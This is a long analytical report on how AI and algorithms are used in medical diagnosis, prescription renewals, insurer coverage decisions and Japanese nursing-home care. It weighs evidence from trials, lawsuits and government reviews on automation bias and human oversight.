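Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. The trial indeed had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it can't show that physicians defer to a machine in particular, which is automation bias in the strict sense. But a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch a chatbot's mistakes still has reason to worry, because these physicians had training, time and freedom to ignore the advice, yet missed many of the errors.

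### Warning signals and citations

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups of physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

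According to the trial's abstract, the group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is more encouraging than Skitka's finding that telling students to verify every instruction made no difference. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, a traffic light on a particular case shows a doctor where to look.

The two trials can't establish that the warnings undid about half of the 14-point harm in the first trial, because they used different physicians and models. The second trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the harm remained. It can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure either, because the same physicians saw both. The interval is wide, and the paper is still a preprint.

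Researchers deliberately put these errors in the advice, and other models may detect planted errors fairly easily. When a model makes its own mistake, models with similar training may make it too, and the light could be green despite the error. A doctor who had learned to trust the light might then check less carefully than before.

Developers often offer citations as a safeguard, since a doctor can check an answer against its source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from the AI system CORA with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

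The citations helped physicians accept good advice, but they were dangerous when they seemed to support a wrong answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if a citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

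Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which citations looked supportive, so physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Other evidence is consistent with their finding, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

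Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors do not simply copy a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without chatbot assistance. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The comparison is weaker evidence about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong, because a few bad decisions among many ordinary ones would barely change the notes as a whole.

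### When the model alone does better

The trials so far concern doctors who accept bad advice. Doctors also reject good advice, which may explain why a model alone has sometimes outscored a doctor using it.

The best-known result came from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six case vignettes. All the physicians could use conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%.

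The scoring may have favoured the model, which can write a full answer in seconds. Physicians earned points for listing three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and up to three next steps, so a physician who knew the diagnosis but wrote little would lose points. The model scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, but this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30, because the model worked through only six cases, three times each.

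Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might do better with training in how to prompt the model, or with prompts built into the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried the second idea in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They used the same vignettes and scoring, but customised GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. One group of clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, and the other wrote down their own answers before seeing it. The table compares these results with Goh's and Chanda's. Goh's figures are medians and the others are averages.

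| | Doctor without AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (Llama 4 with citations) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's result to the customised way of working. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. In Goh's trial, 16% of physicians already used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 39% who used generative AI that often in Everett's. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of clinicians who saw the AI's analysis only afterwards, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again.

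This trial found no statistically significant difference in performance between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it. *AI Consilium* reports the same pattern in another trial by Goh's group, on decisions about patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's opinion was less independent when the clinician answered first, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case separately. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% when the AI had. Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right if the chatbot has already seen the doctor's answer.

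Chanda's headline results do not include the 87.5% for CORA alone, but it follows from the counts, which show that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions that physicians made with its help. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors. They were also wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right, nearly always because they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's. They therefore made 128 errors with its help, compared with 92 for CORA alone.

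The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a reviewer checking a fairly accurate system. The physicians caught 34% of CORA's errors (*c*) and departed from 10% of its correct answers (*w*). To match the accuracy of a system that was wrong 12.5% of the time, they would have needed to keep *w* below about 5%, or below about 2.5% for a system that was wrong 7% of the time.

The physicians still had something to contribute, because they knew some things that CORA got wrong. Either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right in 692 of the 736 decisions, so someone who always chose correctly between them would have scored 94%, better than either alone. But the physicians had no reliable way to tell when to trust their own knowledge.

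### What vignettes leave out

In Goh's trial, clinicians had already summarised each patient's history, examination and test results, which removed much of a doctor's work. In practice, a doctor must first decide what to ask and which tests to order, and patients forget symptoms, mention the important one last, or contradict what they told the nurse. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

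The choice of cases also matters. The researchers picked six from a set of 105, leaving out simple cases and extremely rare diseases. Many cases in ordinary practice are simple, and a chatbot has less to add to them. The Pakistani trials instead exaggerated the average harm, because the advice was wrong in half of the cases, much more often than a doctor would expect from a good system. But a doctor who meets one error in fifty answers may be less alert to it than one who meets three in an hour.

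*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to practice than studies that use written patients. In this randomised study, the AI made suggestions during a simulated conversation, while the physician was still asking questions and forming ideas. Even so, the researchers found a sign of over-reliance. Because the patients were simulated, no one's health depended on the outcome.

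Every model in these trials is also older than the ones doctors can use now. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even GPT-5.1 is no longer current. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on vignettes like these, which would reduce the total harm from over-reliance. But doctors would also find it harder to improve on the models' answers, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. These trials don't show what the net effect would be.

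### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot to test a smaller role for doctors in prescription renewals, in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for patients who request it. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It aims to help patients who struggle to get a renewal because doctors are scarce or expensive.

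The state made this legally possible by agreeing not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, provided the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The agreement does not by itself settle who is to blame if a renewal harms someone.

The system can renew only a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs and that the system verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to give the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Physicians also review its output for the first 250 patients, so the pilot starts with human sign-off and is meant to move to human supervision of exceptions.

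Doctronic's earlier evidence was only loosely related to renewing prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in the company's own study, its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five online urgent-care consultations and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Those patients had new complaints. A renewal is usually simpler but has different risks. The patient may feel well while a drug slowly damages the kidneys, or may have started another medicine that interacts with it.

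In the first results, which cover five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6.5% of all cases (9% of 72%). Once routine review ends, renewals like these would go through unless the software referred them to a clinician. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, or the physician may have been wrong.

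The 91% figure may also be too high. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they were open to the same influence as the doctors in the trials above. According to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true". The state's AI office has begun an independent review, which should be more informative.

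The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah told Medical Economics that the AI prescription-renewal pilot had blindsided them (*Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about it in April. Researchers have also made a service of this kind produce unsafe output.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor. Without it, the system may depend on the patient to report a new diagnosis or a recent blood test. The memorandum compares this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal after barely looking at the record. But to show that the AI is as safe as ordinary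 practice, the state would need to compare patients' outcomes under both arrangements rather than rely on the AI's agreement with the company's physicians.

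## Algorithms that decide how much care a person gets

The software in Utah's pilot may renew a prescription, but it must leave doubtful cases to a clinician. Large American health insurers say they use software in a similar way, letting it help approve care but allowing only a person to refuse it. Outsiders find this hard to check because the insurers hold the records. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, Senate investigators and a federal inspector general, and it includes many claims that no court has tested.

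In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, insurers provide members' benefits under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS pays insurers mainly a fixed sum for each member, so they keep more money when members use less care. Insurers control spending through prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment or stay before they will pay for it. They decided nearly 50 million such requests in 2023, almost two for every member, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post by a critic of the industry. Traditional Medicare decided fewer than 400,000.

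Many of the disputes concern skilled nursing facilities, where people who have left hospital receive daily nursing or therapy while they recover. The insurer decides whether to pay for the admission and, once the patient is there, when to stop paying. The evidence on these two decisions is quite different, though critics of the insurers often treat them as one.

### nH Predict

nH Predict is software for planning stays in skilled nursing facilities. Its developer, naviHealth, manages care after hospital for several insurers, and UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought the company in 2020. The software compares a new patient with the records of about six million others and projects how many days the patient will need in the facility. It also estimates how far the patient's abilities will recover and how much help they will need at home.

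UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company's staff use these projections. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay. The coordinator uses nH Predict to plan the discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. At each review the coordinator may extend coverage but may not end it. If the coordinator cannot tell whether the patient still qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's rules to the patient's records. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and 122 medical directors cover all of naviHealth's work. UnitedHealth maintains that the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

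This account relies on statements by the company's own employees. Even if the account is accurate, the projection can shorten a stay because it influences when someone considers ending coverage. If the projection is too short, the patient's coverage will be reviewed early, and each review is another chance of a denial.

Pressure on the coordinators would also matter, because they choose which cases reach a physician. InsuranceNewsNet, in *Minnesota judge*, recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported from internal documents that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projection of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to every patient, it left staff almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average across many patients, a coordinator could let one person stay longer only by shortening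 other patients' stays. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict is a guide and does not decide coverage.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the lawsuit that his estate and others filed in November 2023, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped because of the nH Predict algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the denial of coverage and the existence of appeals on his behalf. It denies wrongdoing and most of the plaintiffs' allegations about nH Predict.

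In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs' central claim is that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for the human review it had promised its members. The members' Evidence of Coverage document said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The plaintiffs also argue that members would not have paid the same premiums had they known about the substitution.

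The plaintiffs also allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, though only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The inspector general's larger study of appeals shows why the 90% figure is not the AI's error rate, although posts on social media call it one.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) quotes him on the remaining question of whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage. The court will therefore not decide whether Lokken needed more days or whether nH Predict's projections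 are any good. The plaintiffs could lose if doctors made the decisions, even if they made them badly.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued that order on 9 March 2026 on what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. She granted at least part of each of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and of what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board did about the tool. For a sample of 300 patients, it must name the staff involved in deciding to send notices that coverage was ending.

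Elkins refused to give the plaintiffs the tool's data, rules and source code because she did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may still learn whether staff treated the projections as instructions, but they cannot rerun the software to see whether it projects stays that are too short. Elkins also did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions at all, which she called a question for later in the case.

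No court has found that it does. As of September 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial, more than five years after Lokken's stay.

### Appeals as a check

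A patient who thinks an insurer is wrong can appeal, which is the only check in this system that the patient controls. The best figures on appeals come from the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), whose *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The study covered 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage (PALTmed, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials*, 2026).

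The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed their decisions in 95% of the appeals. At these rates, insurers would deny 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients would appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 21. The other 98 or so denials would stand because nobody appealed them.

The 22 appeals are not a random sample of the 120 denials, so they don't show that 95% of all the denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or when a doctor or relative is willing to do the work. An appeal may also include records that the first reviewer never saw, so a denial could be reasonable on the original file and still be overturned. But some of the people with the greatest need are too ill or confused to appeal, which can bias the sample in the other direction.

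Insurers were wrong in between about 17% of denials (about 21 of 120), if every untested denial was right, and about 99%, if every untested denial was wrong. This range counts each reversal as a mistake, which is a little harsh on the first reviewers. HHS OIG concluded more cautiously that insurers initially denied *some* patients necessary care, and that the high rate of reversals raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

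The insurers that reversed 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials don't give in to everyone who appeals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that they reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with more complex needs. They evidently can defend a denial when they want to, but they rarely did so for nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to a letter that two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent to the company in July.

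A better way to measure errors is to draw a sample of denials, appealed or not, and have independent reviewers read the files. HHS OIG did this in a 2022 study of Medicare Advantage. It found that 18% of the payment requests that insurers had denied met the rules of both Medicare and the insurer. The figure covers only payment requests, so it doesn't carry over to admissions. Most of the wrong payment denials in the sample came from errors in how insurers had programmed their systems and from people overlooking things, such as a document, during manual reviews, and removing the software would not have prevented these oversights.

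Appeals leave most of a reviewer's denials unchecked. An insurer that reverses 95% of appeals still avoids paying for more than four-fifths of the admissions it denied, though it may pay for cheaper care instead. It bears little of the harm when one of those denials is wrong. Even patients who win may spend extra days in hospital while they wait. The Medicare Rights Center points to the inspector general's finding that insurers have a financial incentive to refuse nursing-facility care and approve something cheaper, such as therapy at home. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans denied 13% of requests and non-profit plans 8%. That incentive could explain the gap, but so could differences between the plans' members.

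### What the denial rates say about nH Predict

naviHealth handled half of all the requests in the inspector general's study. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. Critics of nH Predict often cite this figure as though it measured the algorithm.

The HHS OIG study was about admissions, whereas nH Predict projects how long a patient will stay and Lokken's case is about the end of a stay. UnitedHealth also states that care coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of admission reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG studied. If that is true, the 97% figure reflects naviHealth's reviewers working without nH Predict. That is hardly reassuring, because UnitedHealth's defence relies on those reviewers as the safeguard.

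In their July letter, the senators ask UnitedHealthcare how many patients in nursing facilities received notices that coverage was ending, how long they had been there, and how many appealed and won. They also ask how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice, and how soon. Patients who have to win the same appeal every few days may eventually give up, and a count of successful appeals would not show that.

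In October 2024 the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. In April 2021, for example, an internal committee approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" on the understanding that a doctor or nurse would still verify the evidence.

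The timing is suggestive, but several things changed at once. UnitedHealth had just bought naviHealth and was routing more of its decisions through it. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where the company states that it does not use nH Predict. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, well below the overall 22.7%, so denials elsewhere must have pulled the average up. But the rate for skilled nursing facilities had also more than doubled in the two years after the purchase. Something about how naviHealth worked probably did raise denials, but it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the cause was the software, the staff or their instructions.

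All three insurers told the Senate investigators that a human reviewer had to make every final denial. But according to the senators' letter, the investigators documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured to hew to machine-generated recommendations". The plaintiffs in Lokken hope to prove this kind of pressure from the coordinators' records. Such pressure would make a rule about who signs a denial fairly useless.

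Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. Reviewers may assume that a resident already has enough nursing, although long-term residence does not normally include daily skilled therapy. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out the reasons for the difference, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

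### Cigna's batches

Cigna, another large insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the bill if the two are not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches. A doctor then signs the denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the complaint alleges batches of denials at about one a second.

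At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the review was nominal.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it does not stop anyone from receiving care because it applies to bills for routine, inexpensive tests that patients have already had. This is a real difference from the nursing-facility cases, since a patient who gets an unexpected bill is worse off but has not been sent home too weak to walk. But the reply does not address the complaint about the signatures, which is that patients who see a doctor's name on a denial will think somebody considered their case. If the list of matches is good enough to decide these claims, a company could openly let the software decide them and take responsibility for the list.

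### The WISeR pilot

CMS is piloting AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), started in six states on 1 January 2026. One private company in each state reviews requests for a list of procedures, including injections for back pain, implants that stimulate nerves, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS has some reason to suspect waste. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites a finding by KFF, a health policy organisation, that Medicare's average spending per use of a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

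CMS lets the companies use AI to assess a request, but a licensed clinician must make every recommendation not to pay. Several states have written similar requirements into law. The clinician's review under CMS's rule could still be a formality, as critics of the pilot argue in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, citing automation bias and heavy workloads.

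The companies' pay depends partly on requests that Medicare does not end up paying for. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, they keep up to 25% of the savings, and CMS's actuary warned that they had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". To offset this incentive, CMS takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

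The strength of that penalty depends on how often patients appeal. Suppose patients in the pilot appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, as they did when denied nursing facility care. A company that denied requests at random would lose its payment on about 17% of its denials and keep it on the rest. The appeal rate in WISeR may be higher, since a doctor who has planned a procedure also has a stake in it. But CMS would deter wrong denials more reliably if it also checked a random sample of denials and charged the companies for their mistakes.

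The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. In September 2026 it released about 1,000 pages, and Cohen (2026) concludes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. Records released in October included letters CMS sent in the pilot's first three months, challenging four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. One patient, Michael Edgerly, could not walk because of back pain. The company in Washington state took three weeks to deny him a steroid injection, and he waited another four weeks for approval.

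The foundation is a critic of the programme, and the records cover its chaotic opening months. A research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* provides better evidence of the programme's overall effect. The letter, reported in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and use of the other listed services fell by 19.5%.

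Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the six states got prior authorization and AI reviewers on the same day. Having to ask permission deters some doctors from requesting care, whether a person or an AI reviews the request.

### The Arkansas formula

Arkansas went further and took the decision away from the nurses who visited patients. Its Department of Human Services pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as getting out of bed, eating and using the toilet. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set their weekly hours of care. From then on, the nurse asked a long list of standard questions and entered the answers into a computer. A formula used some of those answers to sort the person into a group, and the group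 determined the hours.

The state had a respectable reason for the change, because two people with the same needs could get different hours depending on which nurse visited them. Under the formula, some people gained hours and others lost a great many. In a 2018 report for The Verge, Colin Lecher described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 even though her condition had not improved.

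Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours of care, and the mistakes came to light only because its lawyers could question those responsible for the system. The software company had installed a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. Data entry also caused errors. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A nurse setting the hours herself would have been unlikely to make that mistake, but the formula included no other information about the patient that could correct the answer.

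In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain to people why it was cutting their care. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula because the department had not properly informed the public before adopting it. As in the Lokken case, both rulings concerned what the authorities had told people, not whether a formula may set someone's care. A state could satisfy both rulings by publishing its formula and explaining each result, and still cut the same hours.

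naviHealth's staff have more power than the Arkansas nurses had. A coordinator may approve days beyond the projection, and a medical director may decline to end a stay, even if their managers would prefer otherwise. A nurse in Arkansas who could see that a client would not cope no longer had the discretion to add an hour. She was still in the room, and was probably the only person in the process who had met the client, but her job was to enter answers.

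Removing the nurse's discretion changed the kind of error people suffered. A nurse who underestimates cerebral palsy harms her own clients, but the coding mistake affected people across the state at once. The mistake was also easier to prove than a nurse's poor judgement, and correcting it would help everyone affected, but somebody first had to examine the formula. The Lokken plaintiffs won't be able to examine nH Predict in the same way unless the court reconsiders its refusal to give them the rules and source code.

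## Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Arkansas automated a decision about care, while people still provided the physical help. Japan has tried to automate some of that help, as well as some of the monitoring and companionship. Since 2013 its government has paid companies to develop care robots, a term it defines broadly enough to include both machines that lift people out of bed and sensors that warn staff when someone has got up.

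Japanese nursing homes turned to robots mainly because of a shortage of carers. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.3% of people in Japan were 65 or older in 2024, and that recent estimates put the shortage at 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is hard and poorly paid. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

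Other rich countries have filled such jobs with migrants, but Japan admitted few. In 2017 only 213 non-Japanese people passed the exam to become a certified care worker, compared with 65,000 Japanese (Marshall 2023, reviewing James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan*). Wright, an anthropologist, attributes the policy partly to conservative governments' aversion to immigration and partly to hopes of exporting the robots (Tech Won't Save Us, *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*). By 2018 the national government had spent over $300 million on nursing and care robots, while the world market for them was worth $48 million. Individual homes have been less inclined than the government to see robots and migrants as alternatives, and Vogt and Koenig note that many combine several remedies for the shortage.

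From 2015, some prefectures (Japan's regional governments) also helped nursing homes buy robots. They typically paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered this kind of subsidy.

### Three robots at Sakura

Wright spent three months with engineers at the national institute that ran the main care robot project, then seven months in a nursing home he calls Sakura. He reports that the home had 80 residents, whose average age was 89, and 37 care staff. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a significant physical disability. Sakura tried out three robots, each for six weeks.

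Hug was a heavy machine for lifting people. Someone had to bring it to the resident before each lift. A carer then positioned the resident over its arm, pressed a button to raise them, wheeled the machine to a bed, chair or toilet, and pressed another button to lower them. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) adds that Hug could be too large for the rooms and hallways, where it held up everyone else, and that it did not allow for differences between people's bodies.

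Sakura should have been an ideal place for Hug, because staff there lifted residents by hand and more than 80% of the staff reported back pain. Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* gives a figure of 400 lifts a day. This is probably the total for the whole home, since it equals 50 residents at Marshall's figure of eight lifts a day for each resident who needs them. If fetching the machine added one minute to each lift, staff would lose almost seven hours a day between them, close to a full shift.

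The staff also had objections unrelated to time. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview with Danely, Wright recalls that they rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one of them thought the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

Paro, a furry robot seal pup, was meant to comfort residents and keep them company. It had a warm body, learned its name, and cried and wriggled its tail when someone spoke to it or stroked it. A resident with dementia whom Wright calls Ito became strongly attached to it. She wanted to eat with it, took it to her room to be alone, and spoke to people less often. This gave the staff something new to monitor, and they disagreed about it. Some thought Paro was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

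Hundt objects that this account relies on how Ito appeared to other people. Ito may have found the common room overwhelming and used Paro as an excuse to leave it, in which case taking the seal away would have been cruel. Hundt accepts that this is speculation, but so was the staff's worry. Hundt also lists practical barriers to using Paro that other researchers have found, including its cost, the extra work for staff and the risk of infection.

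Pepper, a humanoid robot, was there to help with recreation such as group exercises. The manager was keen for it to sing the national anthem or local songs, but the trial model did not let the home choose its songs. Marshall concludes from Wright's account that the robots were worth little to residents unless staff joined in. A robot that leads the exercises does not free a carer for other work if the carer has to stay and take part.

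All three robots also created chores that nobody had accounted for. Staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move them, and Wright argues that this displaced the more skilled part of the job, talking to residents and getting to know them. The manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough labour, and Sakura did not adopt them. Staff were evidently not against machines in general, since they already kept their records on iPads, and Sakura later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners because no one wanted to clean the floors.

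Wright spent seven months at the home and saw chores that a questionnaire would probably have missed, so his account is good evidence of how a labour-saving device can create work. A study of one home cannot show how common the problem is, and a six-week trial gives staff little time to benefit from a machine after the trouble of learning to use it. But Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought care robots, and found substantial evidence that people had largely stopped using them within a few months.

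### What carers do during a lift

At Sakura, carers talked to residents constantly while lifting them or brushing their teeth. Hundt describes the joking, helping and gossip that usually went on during a lift. Hug could move a resident from bed to wheelchair, but it left less opportunity for these interactions. This matters especially for people with severe dementia, who may no longer start conversations and may get much of their company from whoever helps them dress or sit up.

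Carers also learn how a resident is doing by handling them every day. Wright observed that care workers often sense small changes in how residents interact, which can be early warnings of a health crisis. He calls the engineers' approach "algorithmic care" because they saw care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks. In his three months with them, he knew of only one visit they made to a care home. One can think the engineers overlooked part of the job without believing, as some philosophers do, that care is essentially a relationship.

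But the lifting that brings this contact also hurts carers' backs. In a government survey, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. British employers have had to avoid or reduce hazardous lifting since 1992, and British nurses use hoists. A carer can still joke with someone in a hoist. The loss at Sakura probably came partly from a clumsy machine and an unfamiliar routine, and better equipment might reduce it.

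### Surveys of hundreds of homes

The economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston reached a more favourable view of robots in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a 2024 working paper published in *Labour Economics* in 2025. They used surveys of many Japanese homes from early 2020 and 2022, and found that homes with more robots tended to have more staff and to keep them longer. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they estimated that care staff increased by about 3%, or 1.2 people, when a home doubled its monitoring robots from the average of 7.7.

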